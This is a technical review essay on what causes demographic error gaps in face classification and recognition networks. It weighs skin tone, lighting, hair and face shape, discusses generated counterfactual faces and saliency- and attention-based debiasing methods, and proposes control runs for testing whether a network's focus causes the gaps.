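The second result has no comparison group. The smaller cluster contained 35.2% of the Black men and 11.7% of the Black women, but Krishnan and colleagues don't report the same figures for White or Asian faces, so men and women in those groups might overlap just as much.

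More fundamentally, the clustering doesn't use a gender classifier. A more informative analysis would check whether misclassified women in each group have landmarks closer to men's than correctly classified women do. Warping a face's landmarks while keeping its skin, hair and make-up unchanged would test the effect of face shape directly.

Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts*, compared correctly and incorrectly classified faces. They ran 1,492 photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender through four systems. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.5% for the open-source DeepFace to 98.4% for Amazon's Rekognition, and Black women had the highest error rate in every system. The researchers then aligned the faces in each group by 106 landmarks and averaged the pixels to make a composite portrait. For example, they made one composite of the Black women whom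 a system labelled correctly and another of those it labelled "men".

The composite of misclassified Black women looked darker than the composite of correctly classified ones, and their face shapes also seemed to differ. Owens and colleagues write that darker skin "underlies a bias" to label Black women as men. The composites are compatible with the recolouring experiment, though they appear to contradict it. Black women with darker skin might also have shorter hair or wear less make-up, and the composites would look the same whichever of these properties the system responded to.

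The composites also average uneven numbers of faces. For Kairos, a commercial system, one composite averages 164 women and the other 16. The photographs come from seven collections, so if a system made more mistakes on a collection with dim lighting, its composite of mistakes would look darker. Owens and colleagues describe the comparison as qualitative. A quick way to test their interpretation would be to lighten the skin in the photographs of those 16 women and run Kairos again.

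### Lighting as a rival to skin tone

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that recognition networks make more false matches when both faces in a pair are very dark or very bright. It argues that this happens because a face of medium brightness shows the most detail. Only 24% of the images of Black men and 28% of those of Black women fell within the best brightness range. A camera can correct for this when it takes the picture, so part of the apparent effect of skin tone may come from exposure.

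Overexposure can put lighter-skinned people at a disadvantage in the same way, by erasing facial detail. In the MORPH mugshots that Pangelinan and colleagues studied, White women had lower same-person similarity scores than Black women, which may be because many of the White women's faces were washed out. Of the White women's images with a single peak in brightness values, 40% had almost pure white in at least a quarter of the facial skin.

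When both photographs in a pair had such a single peak, the two groups' scores were 15.6% further apart than in the full dataset. When both had three or more peaks, the scores were 83.5% closer together, although this comparison included only 590 pairs of White women.

Pangelinan and colleagues selected photographs rather than altering them, so two mugshots with matching light may also have been taken around the same time, with the same hairstyle and little ageing in between. Relighting the same photographs would change the light while keeping hairstyle and age the same.

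### Generating faces that differ in one property

An image generator can in principle vary any property, including the hairstyles that Muthukumar and colleagues couldn't edit. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers into a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. They trained simple linear models to predict properties such as hair length from the list. Each model gives a direction in which to change the numbers to make the hair longer, for example.

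From each of 1,000 starting points, the researchers generated eight related faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Paid annotators rated each face for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and realism. The researchers used these ratings as the correct answers, rather than the attributes they had intended each face to have. They removed unsuitable images and young faces, which left 5,335 images.

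The researchers tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. On real parliamentary portraits, both performed worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products did. On the generated faces, changing the skin had no consistent effect on either classifier, but error rates were higher for women with shorter hair than for women with longer hair.

To separate the properties further, they fitted a logistic regression, which models the chance $p$ of an error as

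$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if a face has property $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of that property with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but the effect of skin colour was negligible. The model assumes that the effects add up, which Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is untrue.

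Together with the recolouring experiment, this is fairly strong evidence against skin colour as the main cause, because the two studies altered skin in different ways and tested different classifiers. It also changes which faces to add to the training data. The results on real portraits suggest adding darker-skinned women, whereas those on generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

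The experiment provides less evidence about race as a whole. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 tends to generate White faces, so some of their "dark-skinned" faces may have been typically European faces with darker skin. In that case, a classifier that makes more errors on face shapes common among Black women would still do well on these faces.

### When an edit changes more than was intended

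Generators learn which properties go together in their training photographs, so changing one often changes another. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator sometimes added a beard. When they made a dark-skinned man look female, it tended to add earrings.

They tried to prevent this by adjusting the directions. Suppose the list has only two numbers, hair gets longer in the direction $n_h = (0.8, 0.6)$, and beards get fuller in the direction $n_b = (0, 1)$. A step along $n_h$ then also increases the beard by 0.6. Subtracting the shared part gives a new direction:

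$$v = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_b)\,n_b = (0.8, 0.6) - 0.6\,(0, 1) = (0.8, 0)$$

A step along $v$ lengthens the hair and leaves the beard score unchanged. Some beards still appeared, because the linear models only approximate what a beard looks like. The method also can't remove side effects that nobody thought to measure, such as the earrings.

Side effects like these can hide a classifier's weakness. Longer hair didn't increase the classifiers' errors on men, but the added beards probably offset its effect by making those faces look more male. The earrings might do the same for dark-skinned women by helping a classifier recognise them as women.

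Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *CounterFace*, show how often editing one property of a face changes something else. They generated pairs of faces with and without one of 20 properties, for men and women in four racial groups. They then used vision-language models to check whether each edit had worked and whether anything else had changed. Of the 26,733 pairs that looked natural and had the intended change, only 11,821, or less than half, had no other change.

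When the researchers kept the faulty edits, recognition networks rejected more pairs for most combinations of property and group, so unchecked edits tend to exaggerate a property's effect on recognition. Some faulty edits also passed the checks. When annotators reviewed a sample of the accepted pairs, a majority agreed with the automatic checks on just 62.6% of them. For changes in skin tone on Asian women, the checking model was right only 46.7% of the time, so those results mean little.

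A researcher can reduce these problems by having people rate every edited face, passing the unedited face through the same generator so that both copies have the same artefacts, and reporting side effects separately for each group. Reporting by group is the most important of these for studying an error gap, because an edit that damages one group's faces more than the other's can create a gap by itself.

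### Counterfactual faces for recognition networks

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) tests face recognition with generated faces. The researchers started from 100 faces and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three races (White, Black and Asian). They varied pose, lighting, expression and age in the same way for every version, which gave 48,000 pairs. Because a generated face belongs to no real person, it's unclear which pairs count as the same person. The researchers therefore asked nine people to rate whether each pair showed the same person, dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, and averaged the other five.

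All three recognition networks had their lowest error rates on White faces. Every group had the same range of poses and lighting, so differences in photo conditions can't easily explain this. Pose and expression affected the networks more than lighting did, but the lighting edits only moved a lamp around the face and didn't reproduce bad exposure.

The edit that turned a White face into a Black or Asian one changed the skin, eyes, nose and everything else the generator associates with race. The experiment can therefore show that a network does worse on one group, but not which feature is responsible. Hair does not seem to be responsible, because results were similar after the researchers removed it from the images.

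The generator could also have made faces within the Black and Asian groups look too much alike. The annotators saw no such difference between groups, which counts against this. But Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world, so own-group bias may have affected the ratings.

Ramesh and colleagues edited smaller features and tested six recognition systems. These are the shares of same-person pairs that AdaFace, one of the two most robust systems, rejected after four of the edits:

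| Edit | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 39% | 48% | 1% | 15% | 9% | 21% |
| Face mask | 33% | 53% | 4% | 26% | 11% | 26% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 28% | 15% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Heavy make-up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Sunglasses, which cover the eyes as an occlusion patch would, caused far more rejections for Asian faces than for White or Black ones. Masks, which cover the nose and mouth, also caused the most rejections for Asian faces. These results fit better with AdaFace having less information to spare on Asian faces, whichever region is covered, than with it relying more on the eyes for them. If it relied mainly on the eyes for this group, masks should have caused fewer rejections for Asian faces than for the others.

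The edits themselves may have caused some of these errors. Longer hair had almost no effect on White faces, but AdaFace and Amazon's system each rejected 28% of the pairs of Asian men. This agreement suggests that the generator altered these men's faces along with their hair. Each figure also comes from at most 75 pairs, so the true rate for Asian women with sunglasses, measured at 48%, could be anywhere from about 37% to 59%.

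Skin tone again mattered little. Amazon's system rejected no additional pairs after changes in skin tone, and the other five systems' increases were small compared with those from other edits. Most changes of hair colour and hairstyle also had little effect, at least on the newer systems. But on real photographs from Sony's FHIBE dataset, Xiang and colleagues traced a gap between pronoun groups to variation in hairstyle. Real haircuts can cover the forehead or cast shadows on the face, and CounterFace's checks would reject many edits with such side effects. This helps isolate the effect of hair, but the test may therefore miss some of the ways hair causes errors in practice.

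## Changing what the network relies on

A researcher can change the network instead of editing the faces. If an error gap arises because the network relies on different regions for different groups, training it to rely on the same regions for every group should shrink the gap.

This test only works if the training data and overall accuracy stay about the same. New or reweighted data can shrink a gap without a visible change in the network's focus, as it did for neutral faces in the 2025 study of expression recognition. A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for the best-served group. *Gradient Attention Balance Network* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case, in which an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) cut the standard deviation of four racial groups' accuracies from 1.11 to 0.66 points. Accuracy on White faces fell from 96.2% to 95.2%,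 while the other three groups' accuracies changed by less than 0.1 points.

### Aligning maps across races

Huang and colleagues found that a recognition network's average saliency maps covered a larger area on White faces than on other faces, and suspected that this caused the network's racial bias. Their Gradient Attention Balance Network (GABN) adds three things to the training of a 34-layer recognition network.

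One aligns the maps. For each photograph, the software calculates the gradient of

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(P_{\max}-P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the network's probability for person $i$, $P_{\max}$ is the highest of these, and $N$ is the number of people. The probabilities add up to 1, so $T$ is just $P_{\max} - 1/N$, and the map shows what affects the network's confidence in its top answer. A second network then tries to guess the person's race from the map alone. If it gives race $r$ the probability $q_r$, the recognition network receives the penalty

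$$L_{adv} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4}\log q_r$$

The penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when the second network gives each race a probability of 0.25. If it gives one race 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the penalty is 1.82. The recognition network can therefore reduce the penalty by producing maps that don't reveal race.

GABN also covers small rectangles around the brightest points of each map and trains on the covered photographs, which forces the network to use more of the face. Finally, it adds a term meant to even out the network's confidence across races.

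The training set had 1.3 million images, with about 7,000 people from each of four racial groups. These are the accuracies on RFW, with the standard deviation across groups in the last column:

| Training | White | Indian | Asian | Black | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.18% | 94.67% | 93.72% | 93.98% | 1.11 |
| Random erasing | 96.20% | 95.40% | 94.57% | 94.57% | 0.78 |
| Confidence term | 96.23% | 95.41% | 94.66% | 95.15% | 0.65 |
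| Erasing guided by maps | 96.16% | 95.43% | 94.63% | 95.08% | 0.64 |
| Map alignment | 95.93% | 95.20% | 94.41% | 94.90% | 0.63 |
| All of GABN | 95.78% | 95.21% | 94.51% | 94.71% | 0.56 |

The full method cut the accuracy gap between White and Asian faces from 2.46 to 1.27 points, but a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy on White faces. On a second training set, whose racial mix resembled the world's population, accuracy on Black faces rose from 93.9% to 95.5%, while accuracy on White faces fell by only 0.2 points.

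The middle rows of the table are evidence against the idea that focus was the cause. The confidence term doesn't compare maps, yet it reduced the spread almost as much as map alignment did. Random erasing achieved 70% of the reduction from guided erasing. Huang and colleagues report that random erasing enlarged the highlighted area only slightly, while guided erasing extended it to the whole face. Most of the benefit of erasing therefore didn't require a large change in focus.

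The last four spreads are also too close to rank. RFW has 6,000 pairs per race, so an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Each row shows the best result for that component, and the researchers chose a setting for the confidence term by comparing results on RFW itself.

A further complication is that GABN's loss adds the penalty to the angle between a face and every other person in the training set. This changes the margin, or how strictly training separates people, regardless of any change in the maps. An earlier method that only adjusted margins for different races had already reached a spread of 0.73 on the same training data.

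### Suppressing features linked to race or age

Two years before GABN, in 2021, Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa, in *Attention Aware Debiasing for Unbiased Model Prediction*, used "attention" in a different sense. Their method weights the entries in a network's list of numbers, not regions of the face. They froze a LightCNN-29 and added two small modules after its last convolutional layer. For the list $v$, one module outputs weights $o_m$ for entries that help to predict gender, and the other outputs weights $o_s$ for entries that help to predict race or age. The gender classifier then receives

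$$v_m = o_m \otimes (1-o_s) \otimes v$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry has the value 2 and $o_m$ is 0.9, it contributes 1.62 when $o_s$ is 0.1 but only 0.36 when $o_s$ is 0.8. The loss is $\lambda L_m + L_s$, where $L_m$ measures errors on gender, $L_s$ measures errors on race or age, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

| Test set and groups | Standard training | With both modules | Gap before | Gap after |
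|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, White / Black | 92.5% / 94.2% | 96.0% / 94.8% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| MORPH, under 36 / 36 and over | 91.7% / 95.1% | 93.2% / 95.2% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, White / Asian | 81.5% / 87.0% | 85.4% / 88.1% | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| UTKFace, under 26 / 26 and over | 82.4% / 86.1% | 84.1% / 87.5% | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Every gap shrank and every group's accuracy rose. But in the first row, the gap also changed direction, since the standard classifier was more accurate on Black faces and the new one is more accurate on White faces. Majumdar and colleagues measure bias by the standard deviation between groups, which doesn't show the direction of a gap.

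In a control without the part that suppresses race or age, the age gap on UTKFace grew to about 7.6 points, though overall accuracy hardly changed. The extra layers alone therefore don't explain the smaller gap. The study includes no saliency maps, and one entry in the list can combine information from the eyes, mouth and hair, so it's unclear whether the classifier now relies on different parts of the face.

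### Newer methods mostly leave focus alone

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and three of the researchers involved no longer use attention modules in their newer work. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to separate combinations of ordinary labels, such as "attractive with a big nose" and "attractive without a big nose". The method uses labels on which the original network's accuracy is uneven, and it needs no gender or age labels during training. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) trains gender classifiers with image captions, also without demographic labels.

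Other recent papers still use maps as supporting evidence. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise inside a vision transformer and shows that its maps for "smiling" highlight the mouth and cheeks. *FairReL* (2026) reports more consistent maps across groups for a network that detects deepfakes, but shows just one test image per group from each of two datasets. Neither set of examples can show that the change in focus reduced the error gap.

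The most informative successor, *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026), leaves a trained recognition network and its focus unchanged and alters only how software compares the lists of numbers the network produces for two faces. For each face, it finds the 128 most similar people in a reference set of 54,000 and estimates how crowded that area is from how closely these people's lists resemble each other. The areas around White faces tend to be less crowded, as Tian and colleagues also found in VGG-Face. DenseFace therefore treats the same cosine similarity as weaker evidence of a match in a crowded area.

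This reduced racial bias in several networks without lowering their accuracy. A difference in focus could still have caused the crowding, but correcting the gap didn't require changing that focus.

Networks trained on larger datasets have also outperformed GABN. Bultygov and colleagues list an AdaFace network, trained on WebFace12M, that scores between 98.6% and 99.4% on all four groups in RFW. With no correction for bias, its spread is about 0.39 by the formula that Huang and colleagues used. But accuracy can be similar across groups while other gaps remain. Of two networks in the same paper, the one with more even accuracies had larger racial differences in the similarity scores it gave to pairs of different people.

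### Correcting the necktie shortcut

The clearest example of a correction guided by saliency maps concerns gender bias rather than age or race bias. *DetoxAI* (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for reducing bias in a trained image classifier without retraining it from scratch. Its example is a smile classifier that tends to label people wearing neckties as "not smiling". In CelebA, neckties are highly correlated with being male, so this shortcut could lead to errors that differ by gender.

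Stefanowski, one of the toolkit's developers, describes how saliency maps exposed the problem. The maps highlighted the necktie, and the same method identified the network's units that responded most to it.

To study this shortcut, Sztukiewicz and colleagues varied the correlation between neckties and smiling from 0 to 0.8 in the training data and in the separate set used for the correction. They removed the correlation from the test set. The error gap between people with and without neckties grew as the correlation increased, both before and after correction.

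Besides adjusting the cut-off for "smiling", the researchers tested two kinds of correction that change the network itself. Adversarial fine-tuning continues training the network alongside a second network that penalises unequal treatment of the two groups. ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates photographs with neckties from those without, then reduces the network's dependence on that direction.

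Most of the corrections reduced the gap in equalized odds. An adversarial method that optimises this measure directly reduced the gap most. The ClArC methods also reduced it, although they target only the necktie and never use the error rates. Their effect is fairly good evidence that relying on the necktie contributed to the gap, because the researchers had created this shortcut themselves and then weakened it.

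The ClArC methods also lowered accuracy, so the comparison isn't made at equal accuracy. The plots seem to include a network given ordinary fine-tuning, which could show how much extra training helps by itself, but the paper doesn't discuss its results. A necktie is also an unusually easy target because it sits outside the face in a small, predictable area, whereas wrinkles and face shape overlap with the features that a classifier needs.

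### Locating bias in single attention heads

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. The part that processes images is a transformer with many attention heads, each of which gathers information from different patches of the image. The model adds up their outputs, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution and leave the rest unchanged.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied a version of CLIP with 384 attention heads in its vision encoder, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. To find heads linked to gender or age, they compared each head's average output for an occupation with CLIP's text representations of that occupation and of phrases such as "woman" or "older person". They then replaced the selected heads' outputs with their averages over all the photographs.

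Cramér's V, the measure of bias, is 0 when the predicted occupations for people in the same job don't depend on gender, and 1 when they depend on it as strongly as possible. Replacing four gender heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Replacing ten random sets of heads from the same layers instead left V at 0.381 on average.

The effect was much larger for doctors:

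| Photographs of doctors | Labelled "doctor" before | Labelled "doctor" after | Labelled "nurse" before | Labelled "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13.4% | 29.6% | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Men | 37.2% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 36.7% |

One head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias for this occupation. But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model labelled more nurses as doctors.

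Removing a head can leave a model biased in another direction. Suppose a head adds 2 to the "nurse" score for women and subtracts 2 for men, and 80% of the photographs show men (the numbers are invented). Its average is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-2) = -1.2$$

After the replacement, the head contributes −1.2 to everyone's "nurse" score, so the score falls by 3.2 for women and rises by 0.8 for men. If other parts of the model relied on the old boost for women, the model may now miss many female nurses. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the technique for diagnosis, not for correcting bias.

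Replacing three age heads had little effect on age bias, with Cramér's V falling only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among security guards, the occupation with the largest age bias, the model still labelled only 44.8% of older people correctly, compared with about 90% of young people. There were only 29 older guards, so the 44.8% figure is uncertain. The researchers suggest that information about age is more spread out in the model, or that their method is worse at finding it. They didn't test race.

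The random control is useful but not quite fair. The researchers searched 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds for the lowest bias on the same photographs they used for the final result. They did not search for the best random heads, so testing both on new photographs would be more convincing. The study also doesn't test facial focus, because replacing a head removes everything it contributes, wherever in the image the information came from.

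A more selective approach might cause fewer side effects. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the attention heads that carried a misleading cue and strengthened those that carried useful information about the category. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) found that, in language models, removing only a small, bias-related part of a head's output did less damage than removing the whole head.

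### Why a smaller gap doesn't prove that focus was the cause

A penalty on saliency maps changes the network's weights, and so changes the features it computes as well as the parts of the image it relies on. The penalty also regularises the network by making the training data harder to memorise. This can improve results on new photographs, especially for groups on which the network had overfitted.

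*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows how misleading this can be in models that answer questions about images. It re-examined two methods that train a model to rely on regions people had marked as relevant. The test was hard because answers that were common in the training data were less common in the test data.

| Regions used in training | Accuracy, first method | Accuracy, second method |
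|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved the model by helping it forget misleading patterns in the training answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. The improvement clearly didn't come from relying on the right regions, since a simple penalty that ignored regions altogether reached 48.9%.

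Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found a similar mismatch in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on data in which the disease was correlated with the direction of the X-ray, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. One method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the saliency maps and the areas marked by experts fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Another method increased the overlap to 0.17 but only reached an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

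In artificial images with a misleading box in one corner, however, better focus did come with better accuracy. The necktie is like that box because it lies outside the face. Differences in lighting, skin or face shape are more like the X-rays, where the misleading information can lie inside the region the network should use.

### Control runs

For a method like GABN, a few extra training runs could separate the effect of focus from these side effects. Each should use the same photographs, network and number of training steps:

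| Run | Result that would point to focus |
|---|---|
| Standard training, repeated from different starting weights | The gap stays clearly larger than with aligned maps |
| Map alignment between arbitrary groups | The gap hardly shrinks |
| Random erasing of the same total area | The gap hardly shrinks |
| A confidence or margin penalty that ignores maps | The gap shrinks only when the maps also become more alike |
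| Training that pushes the races' maps further apart | The gap grows |

For the arbitrary groups, the researcher should assign each person at random to one of four groups and keep all their photographs together. The second network can then learn to recognise the groups from individual people's maps. If the researcher shuffled the labels of single photographs instead, the network could learn little, and the penalty would have almost no effect.

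Huang and colleagues ran versions of the third and fourth controls. Random erasing shrank the gap considerably, which is evidence against focus as the main cause. For the confidence term, they would also need to report whether the maps became more similar.

The researcher should save several versions of each network during training, compare those with similar overall accuracy, and report each group's accuracy separately. The final maps should come from a method not used in training, such as occlusion, because a network trained to produce similar gradient maps may learn to do so while still relying on different parts of the face.
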